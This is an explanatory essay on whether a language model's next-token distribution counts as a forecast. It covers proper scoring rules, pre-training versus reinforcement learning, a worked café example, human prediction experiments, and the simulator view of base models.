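# Is a Language Model's Next Token a Prediction? Scoring, Falsifiability, and the Difference Between Forecasting and Optimising

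## What a language model outputs, and what a forecast requires

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns probabilities for what might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which people often call "next-token predictors", whether to explain them or to belittle them. People disagree about whether the name fits. When a weather service predicts rain, the forecast can be checked against the next day's weather. A model that writes an essay also works with probabilities, but it is much less clear what the essay predicts or what it could be checked against. Some people therefore prefer to say that the model samples, chooses or answers.

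### How a model writes

Models read and write in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and sometimes a punctuation mark or a space. A model's context is the tokens available to it at a given moment, including what a user typed and what the model has written so far. Given a context, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution.

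After the model outputs the distribution, ordinary software picks one token using a procedure called a decoding rule. One rule, sampling, draws a token at random according to the distribution, so a token with probability 0.2 is picked about one time in five. Another rule always picks the most likely token. The software then adds the token to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the response is complete.

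Nowhere in this loop does the model return a probability for a whole sentence, but one follows by multiplication. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the prompt as the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and the completion as $x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T$, and gives the probability of sampling that completion as

$$p(x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \prod_{\tau=t}^{T-1} p(x_{\tau+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_\tau).$$

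If the first token of an answer has probability 0.6, and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the pair has probability 0.3. Even an ordinary, sensible paragraph of a few hundred tokens has a tiny probability, because the probabilities of all its tokens are multiplied together in this way.

### Whether there is a right next token

A language model repeatedly takes in a context and outputs a probability distribution over the next token. It does this at every stage of training and use, but engineers compare the distribution with different things at different stages.

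In pre-training, the first stage, the model trains on existing text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, illustrates this with a run of five tokens. The training program shifts the run by one place, so the first four tokens serve as inputs and the last four as targets, which makes four exercises. At each position, a mask blocks the later tokens from the model. The model returns a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and the program adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. Boris the Brave (2026), in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, puts the number of repetitions in the tens of trillions.

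In pre-training, the right next token at each position is the one that appears in the text, whether or not the text is accurate. If a text wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the right next token. As Raschka points out, pre-training supplies no labels for factual correctness.

A base model, which has been through pre-training alone, makes a poor assistant. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper gave GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, the words "who was the president in 1880". It continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire" and more invented text like it. Piper grants that GPT-2 is weak, but she points out that questions in a base model's training text are often not followed by answers.

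Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It has two parts, and the difference between them matters to whether the next token is a prediction. In one part, engineers collect instructions with good responses and train the model on the responses in the same way as before. *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (Dalvi, 2025) stresses that the training objective here is still the next token. The correct token is still the one in the example response. This part uses far less text than pre-training. FLAN, an early model of this kind, was trained on about 250 million tokens of examples after 2.49 trillion tokens of pre-training.

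In the other part, reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole response, a grader gives it a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to increase the reward. The grader may be a second model that has learned which answers people prefer, or an automatic check, such as whether the final line of a calculation is correct. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that training on automatically checked rewards became the major new stage in 2025. Reinforcement learning has no right next token, because the reward is for the response as a whole. Two solutions to the same problem can begin with different words, take different routes and both receive the full reward. However, the recipe Dalvi describes for learning from human preferences also mixes in some ordinary pre-training text and penalises the model for drifting far from its earlier distributions, so next-token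 targets can remain in this stage alongside the reward.

When someone types a request to a trained model, nobody has written the continuation yet. The request may well have a right answer, but it has no right next token in the pre-training sense, which is the token that came next in an existing text.

Whether there is a right next token depends more on whether the model is being run on text somebody else wrote than on whether its training is finished. An engineer can run a finished assistant over yesterday's newspaper without letting it write anything, and compare its distribution at each position with the token printed there, which counts as the right next token for the duration of the test.

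### What a forecast needs

Suppose a weather service puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 per cent. Assessing this forecast requires a claim, the 70 per cent; an outcome, rain or no rain, that does not depend on the claim; and a rule for scoring the claim against the outcome. The service must also state its number without access to the outcome, or it would be reporting the weather.

The independence of the outcome is the easiest of these to overlook. A man who announces that he is about to raise his left arm, and then raises it, has made a claim that came true, but nobody would credit him with skill at forecasting. The rule matters as well, since a badly built one can pay forecasters to exaggerate. (Statisticians call a rule proper if reporting one's real probabilities gives the best expected score.)

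Pre-training fits this description closely. The claim is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and the outcome is the token that actually comes next in the text. Its author chose that token long before the model existed, and the mask prevents the model from seeing it. The scoring rule is the loss that training reduces.

When a language model is in use, its output doesn't meet the second requirement, because the software picks the next token from the model's own distribution. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 and the software samples, "Sydney" comes next about nine times in ten, whether or not it is correct. Agreement between the distribution and the token is therefore not evidence of accuracy. Calling the output a prediction requires identifying some other outcome that it predicts. There are several candidates, and people in this debate regularly confuse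 them.

### Four things that might be scored

Suppose a model, given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Canberra" and 0.2 to "Sydney", and spreads the remaining 0.2 over "a", "not", "the" and thousands of other tokens. The software samples a token and happens to draw "Sydney". It continues sampling and produces the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney, on the Pacific coast."

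The distribution is the whole list of probabilities. One can compare it with the token that follows these words in an existing text, or with the frequencies of the tokens that follow them across many texts. In an encyclopaedia the next token will probably be "Canberra", and in a list of popular misconceptions it may be "Sydney". The software draws a token only after the list is complete, so the draw does not affect the list's score.

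The sampled token, "Sydney", either matches an existing text or doesn't, and this comparison does not use the model's probabilities. Another draw from the same distribution would most likely have given "Canberra".

The finished text is the complete sentence, which people can grade for spelling, tone, usefulness, truth or anything else they care about. The examples of valid text in *Why language models hallucinate* include a correct count of the letters in a word and an admission of not knowing somebody's birthday. Its examples of errors include a wrong birthday and a misspelled greeting, which makes no factual claim.

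The claim about the world, that Sydney is the capital of Australia, is false, and a reader can check it in an atlas without any reference to tokens. The same claim could be made in French or with the words in a different order. A text may contain a dozen claims or none. If the software had drawn "a", the sentence might have become "The capital of Australia is a favourite question in pub quizzes", which names no city.

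Success on one of these does not ensure success on another. A model may assert falsehoods precisely because it matches the frequencies of human writing very well, since people write falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* shows that, under certain assumptions, training data without errors would not fully prevent this. It considers arbitrary facts, whose truth nobody could work out from the training data, and models whose probabilities match that data in a certain statistical sense. Such a model produces false statements of this kind at a rate close to the share of the facts that occur exactly once in training. Conversely, a model that put 0.99 on "Canberra" after every occurrence of our five words would make a true claim each time but would be a poor guide to how people's sentences continue.

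### The public argument of 2026

Piper's article disputed a June 2025 essay in *The Atlantic*, in which Tyler Austin Harper described the writing of language models as statistically informed guesses about which word comes next. She accepted that description of pre-training but denied that it fits the finished assistants. A reader replied under the article in The Argument that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that later training merely shifts the distribution. Scott Alexander then sided with Piper against such replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argued that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" confuse the process that shaped the system with how the system works inside. A process that rewards prediction may produce a system whose inner workings don't look like guesses about tokens. Boris the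 Brave joined the discussion in May.

Part of this quarrel is about how capable language models are. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, observed that many people say "next-token predictor" to imply that the systems can do nothing interesting, and that many others reject the phrase because of that implication. But someone can think the systems are very capable and still call them predictors.

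In the same September discussion of an essay by Garrin McGoldrick, a commenter objected to the word "prediction" itself. "Predictions are binary, optimizations are fuzzy," the commenter wrote. If a model is predicting, the commenter argued, each result should be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it wrong, and one should be able to score the output against the thing it predicts. Novel text cannot be scored this way, because the thing it predicts would have to exist already. On this view, people say "prediction" when they should say "optimisation", the search for whatever scores best on some measure.

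The remark about binary predictions is the weakest part of this argument. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain turns out neither true nor false, but meteorologists still score such forecasts. The appeal to optimisation also needs repair, because pre-training is itself optimisation for prediction. Another commenter made a better distinction, between optimising a model to match the next token in existing text and optimising it for a reward. The point about novel text is the serious one. It applies most strongly to the finished text and the picked token. It is less clear that it applies to the distribution, and it hardly seems to apply to the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which anyone can check however novel the sentence around it. One participant in the discussion did locate the prediction in the distribution, on the ground that the model only supplies odds and the surrounding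 software picks the token.

Four positions have come out of all this:

- Every next-token distribution is a forecast, which one can score against the token that follows, whatever training the model has had.
- Text that a model writes for itself forecasts nothing, because the model's own output supplies the next token and there is no independent outcome to compare it with.
- Reinforcement learning turns the token from a forecast into a choice, which the model makes because of the reward it leads to (Boris the Brave and Dalvi both argue this).
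- Only a probability that the model states in its answer, such as "70 per cent", is a sound forecast about the world, and the probabilities of its tokens are something else, as Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, maintain.

Someone can hold more than one of these four views. For example, they could think that the text a model writes, considered as text, forecasts nothing, but that a percentage stated in it is a forecast about the world.

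### A café with three drinks

Suppose a café keeps an accurate written log in which every entry begins "The customer ordered" and ends with "tea", "coffee" or "juice", each of which is a single token. Over the long run, tea makes up 0.5 of the entries, coffee 0.3 and juice 0.2. A language model given the opening words of an entry assigns a probability of 0.7 to tea, 0.2 to coffee and 0.1 to juice. These probabilities rank the drinks in the right order, but the one for tea is too high.

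*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) makes roughly this kind of comparison, between model probabilities and cloze probabilities, which are the shares of people who complete a given sentence with a given word. Even Pythia-2.8B, the model that agreed best with the human answers, had major deficiencies in the probabilities it gave to the words people chose.

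The model's probability of 0.7 for tea is too high by 0.2 when compared with the café's log. If the model writes a new log by sampling, about 700 of every 1,000 entries will read "tea", but none will record a real order. If a trainer rewards the model for naming the drink that a real customer ordered, its best policy is to write "tea" every time. If someone asks how likely the next customer is to order tea, the model might correctly write "50 per cent" while still assigning a probability of 0.7 to the token "tea" in the log.

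## The case that every next-token distribution is a scored forecast

The model in the café gave tea a probability of 0.7, but customers order tea only half the time. If every next-token distribution is a forecast, this is an ordinary forecasting error, like a weather service overestimating the chance of rain, and we can measure it with meteorologists' tools.

On this view, pre-training consists of trillions of forecasts, each scored by the loss function. A weather service that issued one forecast a day would need nearly three billion years to make a trillion.

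All those rounds of scoring would mean little if the formula were a bad one. Much of the case therefore rests on a mathematical result that, under the usual formula, no report scores better on average than the true probabilities.

### Two ways to score a forecast

Paying a forecaster £1 times the probability she gave to what happened encourages her to exaggerate. Under this rule, she earns £0.70 if she gave tea a probability of 0.7 and the customer orders tea. If she reports the café's true frequencies, she earns an average of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = £0.38. If she claims to be certain of tea, she earns £1 half the time and nothing the other half, which averages £0.50.

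The log score uses the logarithm of that probability instead. If a forecast $p$ gives outcome $i$ the probability $p_i$, and $i$ happens, the score is

$$S(p, i) = \ln p_i.$$

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so engineers usually flip the sign and call the result a loss, which training should reduce. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, 0.69 nats if it gave 0.5, 2.30 for 0.1, 4.61 for 0.01, and infinite for 0.

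Glenn Brier proposed the other classic rule in 1950, for weather forecasts. The Brier score looks at the whole distribution. It counts the outcome that happened as 1 and every other outcome as 0, and adds up the squared differences from the forecast. As a cost, this is

$$\sum_j (\delta_{ij} - p_j)^2,$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the rest. When a customer orders tea, the model's forecast costs 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. When she orders juice, it costs 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.9² = 1.34.

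Both rules are strictly proper. Under the standard definition, given in Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (2007), a rule is proper if a forecaster who expects outcomes to follow a distribution $q$ gets her best expected score by reporting $q$, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. An earlier version of the paper (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes the idea's spread through meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s.

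The distribution $q$ can represent a forecaster's beliefs or the actual frequencies of outcomes. For a human forecaster it usually represents her beliefs, and a strictly proper score rewards her for reporting them honestly. If $q$ represents frequencies, the score rewards accuracy. The frequency reading suits language models better because it doesn't require us to decide whether a model believes anything.

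### Why the true distribution wins

Suppose outcomes follow $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. Her average cost under the log score is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

The entropy does not depend on $p$, so the forecaster's report can affect only the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

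It remains to show that the divergence is zero for $p = q$ and positive for everything else. For every positive number $x$, $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Putting $p_i/q_i$ in place of $x$, and summing over the outcomes that can actually happen, gives

$$-\sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i} \;=\; \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} \;\le\; \sum_i q_i \left(\frac{p_i}{q_i} - 1\right) \;=\; \sum_i p_i - \sum_i q_i \;\le\; 0.$$

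The last step holds because the $q_i$ add up to 1 and the $p_i$ to at most 1. So the divergence is never negative. It is zero only if $p_i/q_i = 1$ for every outcome, which means that the forecaster reported $q$ itself. (If she gave probability 0 to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite, and the claim holds anyway.)

The café shows the sizes involved.

| Report for tea, coffee, juice | Average log cost (nats) | Average Brier cost | Top guess correct |
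|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.030 | 0.62 | 50% |
| The model: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.122 | 0.68 | 50% |
| Certain of tea: 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 1.00 | 50% |

The entropy is 1.030 nats, and the model's overconfidence about tea adds a divergence of 0.092. Certainty in tea has an infinite expected log loss because some people order coffee. The Brier score penalises that certainty less severely, but it puts the three reports in the same order. Its gap between the model and the true frequencies, 0.06, is the sum of the squared errors in the three probabilities, so the Brier score too is at its best only when those errors are all zero. The last column is the same for all three reports, since all of them name tea.

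In the long run, nobody who sees only the words "The customer ordered" can get the average loss below 1.030 nats, because customers order different things. More information may lower this minimum. If the log also recorded the time of day, and people who came in before nine nearly always had coffee, the morning orders would be much easier to forecast. A positive loss therefore doesn't show that a model has failed to forecast, just as a 50 per cent chance of rain is not a failed forecast when it rains on half of such days. Nobody knows the minimum for ordinary prose, and whether such text has a true distribution at all, as the café's orders do, is a separate question.

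### From a token to a document

Adding up the log scores of a document's tokens gives the score of the whole document as a single forecast, because the document's probability is the product of its token probabilities and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, their log losses are 0.511 and 0.693 nats. These add up to 1.204 nats, the loss for a single outcome with probability 0.3. This partly answers the common complaint that scoring one token at a time rewards a trivial, short-sighted skill.

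*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that fitting the distribution over whole texts is the same task as fitting all the next-token distributions, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. On a given corpus, minimising the divergence is also the same as maximum likelihood, the long-established statistical method of choosing the parameters under which the data are most probable. Aboulalaâ adds that no term in this objective refers to the world, so the forecasting view has to accept that the forecasts are only of text.

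Small errors in single distributions add up quickly. In a log of 1,000 entries with 500 teas, 300 coffees and 200 juices, the model's total log loss on the drinks is 1,122 nats, compared with 1,030 for the true distribution. The 92-nat gap means this sequence of drinks is about 10⁴⁰ times more probable under the true frequencies than under the model.

Engineers often convert the average log loss per token into a perplexity by raising $e$ to the power of the loss in nats (or, equivalently, 2 to the power of the loss in bits). A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over $k$ tokens has a perplexity of $k$, so one can read perplexity as the number of equally likely tokens the forecaster was, in effect, undecided between. In the café example, the true frequencies have a perplexity of 2.80 and the model has a perplexity of 3.07.

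The measurement means most on text that the model did not train on, since a model may have memorised parts of its training text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, report both kinds for three open models on the Pile, a large public collection of text. On passages from outside the training set the perplexity was 29.3 for a model with 125 million parameters, 17.8 for one with 1.3 billion and 12.5 for one with 6 billion. On training passages it was 22.8, 12.9 and 9.6. (The margins on the held-out figures are wide, about 11 points either way for the smallest model.)

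A perplexity is hard to interpret without knowing the text it was measured on. Legal boilerplate is easier to forecast than poetry, just as the weather is easier to forecast in some places than in others. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations. For language models, the text must also be divided into tokens in the same way.

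### Training on other proper scores

Nearly all language models train on the log score for a practical reason, although many other rules are strictly proper. The log score uses only the probability of the outcome that occurred, a property statisticians call locality, and every proper rule with this property is the log score up to rescaling and added constants. The Brier score also uses the probability of every outcome that didn't occur. Computing it for a whole text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would mean summing over about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts.

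Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, avoided this problem by scoring each token separately, so the sum runs only over the vocabulary. They tried the Brier score and the spherical score, which divides the probability of the actual token by the Euclidean length of the vector of all the token probabilities. If training under any of these rules gets every next-token distribution right, the distribution over whole texts is right too.

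When they trained models from scratch to translate and to summarise news, the models learned fastest and performed best with the log score, followed by the spherical score and then the Brier score. The team suspect that the log score produces stronger corrections early in training, and they note that they used settings others had chosen for the log score.

Results improved when they took models already trained on the log score and switched rules for the remaining steps. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, English-to-German translation rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and to 28.07 with the spherical score. For LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, they changed the rule only while it trained on 52,000 example instructions and responses, and the gain was much larger, from 25.42 to 29.15 with the Brier score.

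It may seem odd that rules with the same best report should produce different models. But strict propriety only fixes where the best report lies, and real models never get there. Short of it, the rules weigh errors differently. The log score punishes a near-zero probability without limit, while the Brier cost of a single forecast cannot exceed 2. When Shao and colleagues continued training a translation model on the Brier or the spherical score, both of these scores improved and so did the translations, while the log score got markedly worse. So two imperfect forecasters may have no fact of the matter between them as to which is better, until somebody picks a rule. (BLEU, in any case, grades finished translations, so a gain there is a gain in writing and may or may not be one in forecasting.)

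Engineers also sometimes make the scoring rule improper on purpose. Label smoothing, for example, spreads a small share of each training target, say 10 per cent, evenly over all tokens to discourage overconfidence. In the café example, the best report under this rule would be roughly 0.483, 0.303 and 0.213, which is a little flatter than the true distribution. The output can still be scored as a forecast, but the training has biased it.

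### People in the same contest

If pre-training is a forecasting contest, people can enter it too. Shlegeris and colleagues, most of them then at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, had people do so in two experiments published in December 2022.

In one, 60 people played an online guessing game for 30 dollars an hour. Some were staff or advisers of the lab, and others came from a Facebook group. The website showed players a passage of web text one token at a time. Before each token appeared, they named the one they thought most likely to come next. Over 18,530 guesses, the players averaged 29 per cent correct. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, scored 56 per cent on the same collection of text, and even the model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and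 32 per cent.

The game tested single answers, and as the café table shows, a top guess is little guide to the full distribution. Measuring a person's perplexity is harder, because nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every token. The team therefore showed 54 people a passage with two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one generated by GPT-2, and asked how likely it was that a given one was real. The players chose among 11 answers from 1 to 99 per cent. They earned points under a log score, weighted so that they gained nothing by guessing how GPT-2 picks its tokens. From 1,640 of these comparisons, the team estimated the perplexity the players would have had over the full vocabulary. It was worse than that of GPT-2, which was already a small model at the time.

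The team do not claim a precise figure for human performance, with good reason. Some players found the scoring confusing, and people are poor at putting numbers on their confidence, which the log score penalises heavily. Tokens are also an unfamiliar unit. When the team counted only guesses at whole words, which were 62 per cent of the tokens, the gap in the guessing game shrank considerably, although it is unclear how much of that was due to the unfamiliar units.

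Still, the earlier evidence that humans predict better than language models was weak. One circulating estimate put human perplexity at 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced it to a study in which people rated how human various sentences looked. The estimate came from fitting a curve to the ratings of some language models and extending it far beyond the data. They also mention another experiment, on a podcast transcript, in which 50 people together correctly guessed 28 per cent of the next words and GPT-2 guessed 36 per cent.

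People lose the contest even though they write far more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing requires only one reasonable continuation, whereas the contest requires probabilities for all the plausible ones. It also rewards knowledge that a writer doesn't need, such as how common a rare surname is. The result is good evidence for the forecasting view, since it is hard to describe what the small models were better at except as forecasting text.

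### Harder than writing

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already drawn a bolder conclusion from the same gap by 2023. His post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is a reply to people who thought a system that learns from human text can never become cleverer than the humans who wrote it.

Yudkowsky's first example is a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Suppose a line reads 8,633, 89, 97. The author picked 89 and 97 and quickly multiplied them, but the forecaster sees 8,633 first and has to work out the primes. If each number is a single token and the smaller prime always comes first, the product determines the next token, so the lowest possible loss under the log score is zero. A model that knew only that a prime below 100 was coming would spread its probability evenly over 25 candidates, for a loss of 3.22 nats.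 It could avoid that loss only by factoring the number. With primes hundreds of digits long, no known method on an ordinary computer would do this in a reasonable time, and Yudkowsky says that GPT will not manage large ones. His point is that a model can keep improving its score well past the ability of whoever wrote the text.

More ordinary text has the same feature. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which the researchers could not have known beforehand. A news story reports events that nobody foresaw. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a later version of the argument about the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night without finding the laws behind it. A model forecasting the next entry in Brahe's journal would score better the more it understood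 about how planets move. But according to a note on the same page, language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, so rewarding understanding doesn't guarantee that training produces it.

An exchange under Yudkowsky's post shows how much forecasting text can differ from writing it. Imagine a list in which each line gives a hash and then the phrase it was calculated from. A hash is a scrambled code that a computer can easily calculate from a phrase but cannot feasibly turn back into it. A system could forge a convincing line by choosing a phrase, calculating its hash, and writing the hash before the phrase. The same system would forecast badly, because it would put most of its probability on one hash and nearly always be wrong. A model that cannot break the code scores best by giving every possible character equal probability at each position in the hash. Sampling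 from that forecast, the best available to the model, produces a random code followed by an unrelated phrase, which is a poor forgery.

Yudkowsky ended with the stronger claim that it is a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human, and inferred that it would be surprising if such models came to think as humans do. One commenter agreed that nothing caps the task at human level but rejected these further claims. The commenter argued that human brains also constantly predict their sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Comparing the difficulty of the two tasks requires a standard of performance for each, and no standard is clearly the right one. The difficulty of a perfect score also does not show what a system with limited resources will learn. For example, some people try to predict lottery numbers, but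 we can infer little about human minds from how hard that is.

Yudkowsky replied that the post was only meant to answer the argument for a human ceiling. The two agreed on that point, and the commenter seems right about the rest. The prime products show that the author's ability doesn't limit the score. They don't show how close any model comes to the best possible score, or by what inner process. Whether a model simulates the people whose text it predicts is a separate dispute.

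### Text that already exists

One might object that predicting the next token in a training text is not forecasting, because a forecast must be about something that has not happened yet, and the author finished the text years ago.

Ordinary usage is looser than that, and allows a forecast of something that has already happened or already exists, as long as the forecaster has no access to the outcome. A geologist can forecast what a drill will bring up from two kilometres down, although the rock has been there for millions of years. Her forecast would test her skill just as well if somebody had already drilled the core and locked it away, as long as she hadn't seen it.

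Statistics has a well-developed method built on this condition. Philip Dawid named it "prequential", short for predictive sequential, and set it out in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). It judges a way of learning from data by going through the data in order, forecasting each item from the earlier ones and comparing the forecast with the actual item. In *Prequential Analysis*, a tutorial for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Dawid explains that no observation contributes to its own forecast. If one did, the way of learning would look better than it is. According to the tutorial's NeurIPS summary, the method works even when the data have no natural order. If that is right, what matters is the information the forecaster has been given before each forecast, not the dates of the events.

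Pre-training meets the condition well, though not perfectly. The mask hides the later tokens, and during a single pass through the training data the program scores the model on each passage before adjusting it on that passage. But if the program goes through the same text again, or the data contains several copies of it, the model may have memorised the answer, in which case its score partly measures memory. Comparing results on training text and held-back text shows how much this matters. For the three open models on the Pile, the effect on the top guess was negligible. Shlegeris and colleagues found that the largest was right 57.9 per cent of the time on training passages and 58.0 per cent on held-back passages.

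A more awkward objection is that it is easy to score things that aren't forecasts. Suppose the tiles on the café wall are 70 per cent green, 20 per cent white and 10 per cent brown. Anybody can pair the colours with tea, coffee and juice, and the wall then has a log loss of 1.122 nats, the same as the model's, though nobody thinks the wall is forecasting. Defenders of the forecasting view could appeal to the prequential principle, on which the quality of a series of forecasts depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes, not on how the forecaster arrived at them. But the principle only covers how good the numbers would be as forecasts, so it leaves open whether they are forecasts.

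The better answer is that the training program repeatedly adjusted the model's numbers according to how they scored against text the model could not see, and nothing similar happened to the tiles. This holds for a base model at every position in every context, which is why the forecasting view is so hard to resist for base models. Reinforcement learning then changes the numbers according to the rewards that whole responses earn. An engineer can still compute the resulting assistant's perplexity on existing text, but being able to do so is, by itself, no better evidence of forecasting than it was for the wall.

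## The case that text the model writes itself forecasts nothing

Pre-training works as forecasting because the model's predictions are scored against text that somebody else has already written. When the model generates text, the next token is whichever one the software picks, so there is no independent token to compare it with.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, develops this argument in an essay on hallucinations, errors and dreams, and summarises it in *how to outwit generative ai*, an interview with the newsletter Cognitive Resonance. He compares a language model with a machine-learning system that detects birds in photographs. The bird detector does the same job in use as in training. A new photograph either contains a bird or doesn't, even if nobody ever checks. A language model's training looks similar, since the model predicts the hidden end of an existing text. In use, the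 prompt looks like another text with its end hidden, but "there is no text at the end". Fraser says that if a user types "hello", there is no correct next token.

Other writers make the same point using the term "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements. Oliver Bown, who researches creative uses of computers, suggests in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong* that everything GPT does is a hallucination, because the model never checks its output against anything outside itself. Karpathy, quoted by Willison in December 2023, called language models "dream machines" and said that people speak of hallucination only when the dream is factually wrong.

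A model's answer to "What is two plus two?" can still be right or wrong even though, as Fraser argues, there is no hidden token for it to match. The correct sum is four whether the answer begins with "Four" or "The".

### Scoring a model on its own text

Suppose we ignore the problem and score the model anyway, treating the tokens it samples as the outcomes. The average log loss of a forecast $p$, when outcomes follow a distribution $q$, is the entropy of $q$ plus the divergence between the two. If the software samples the outcomes from $p$ itself, then $q = p$, and the average loss is

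$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \;+\; \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p_i} \;=\; -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The divergence vanishes because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Only the entropy of the model's own distribution is left. For the café model, this is

$$0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.609 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.802 \text{ nats}.$$

The same model had an average loss of 1.122 nats on the drinks real customers ordered. It appears to forecast its invented customers much better than the real ones. The table also includes three other forecasters, one of which gives each drink a probability of one third.

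| Forecaster | Average loss on real orders (nats) | Average loss on its own sampled log (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 1.030 | 1.030 |
| One third each | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| The model | 1.122 | 0.802 |
| Certain of tea | infinite | 0 |

The forecaster that is certain of tea gets the worst possible score on real orders and a perfect score on its own log. A model that answered every prompt by repeating one word forever would also get a perfect score on its own text.

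Calibration doesn't help either, because sampling produces it automatically. Of the tokens to which the model gives a probability of 0.7, sampling picks about 70 per cent. If the model gave "tea" a probability of 0.7 for each of 1,000 log entries and only 500 came out as "tea", we would suspect a fault in the random-number generator.

The same result holds beyond the café example and under any strictly proper scoring rule. When outcomes follow $p$, the best report is $p$, so no other forecaster can beat a model at forecasting that model's own text. This is as true of an untrained network with random settings as it is of the best model. A model's loss on its own samples measures how widely it spreads its probabilities and does not measure whether they are accurate.

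The perfect calibration requires plain sampling. If the software always picks the likeliest token, every entry in the new log is "tea", even though the model gave tea a probability of only 0.7. The model seems underconfident about its own writing, with a loss of 0.357 nats per entry. This mismatch comes from the decoding rule, so it isn't evidence about the café either.

Fraser is therefore right that the token the software picks cannot test the distribution it came from. But the distribution can be a forecast of something other than that token.

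### A forecast of how such a text would continue

People who call the distribution a forecast can say that it is a conditional one, about how a text would continue if it began with these words. Insurers make conditional forecasts when they estimate what it would cost to rebuild a house if it burned down. Most insured houses never burn down, so most of these estimates are never checked. They are still forecasts, and the insurer has a track record from the houses that did burn. A base model has a similar record on human-written text that it did not train on.

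Fraser comes close to granting this for base models. When the interviewer asked what the next word is the next word *of*, he answered that for a base model it is the next word according to all the text in human history. He didn't know exactly what that meant but could imagine it meaning something. He finds the question much less clear for assistants trained on people's ratings.

On this view, a sampled text is a simulation run from the forecast. A weather model takes today's conditions, calculates the conditions a short time later, and repeats. One run produces one possible tomorrow, perhaps with a shower over Leeds at three o'clock. Meteorologists run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and their forecast is the share of runs in which it rains, not the shower in any single run. Similarly, each continuation a language model writes for an unfinished detective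 story is only one way the story might go. If the butler is guilty in 600 of 1,000 continuations, the model's forecast is a 60 per cent chance that such a story ends with a guilty butler.

The best-known statement of this idea is *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. It compares a base model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how one state of the world leads to the next, and applying them repeatedly from a starting state produces a history. Similarly, a language model provides a rule for getting from a stretch of text to the next token. Applying that rule repeatedly produces people, arguments and plots, which janus calls simulacra and compares to the things in a physical world. A character in a simulated story may want to rob a bank even though the rule has no such goal.

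The essay ties the idea to proper scoring. Pre-training rewards accurate probabilities for each next token, so a better model generates text that is harder to distinguish statistically from its training text. Training therefore favours realistic text over correct text.

The physics comparison also shows how a simulated text can be wrong. As janus points out, someone who has guessed the wrong laws can still run a simulation, but it will systematically diverge from reality. For example, the café model's log records 700 teas in every 1,000 entries, which makes it a poor simulation of a café that sells 500, however closely the log matches the model's own probabilities.

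The essay also explains why base models don't learn to repeat one word forever. A model in pre-training never writes any text, so it cannot improve its score by steering towards text that is easy to predict. A program that scored a model on its own samples would reward that steering.

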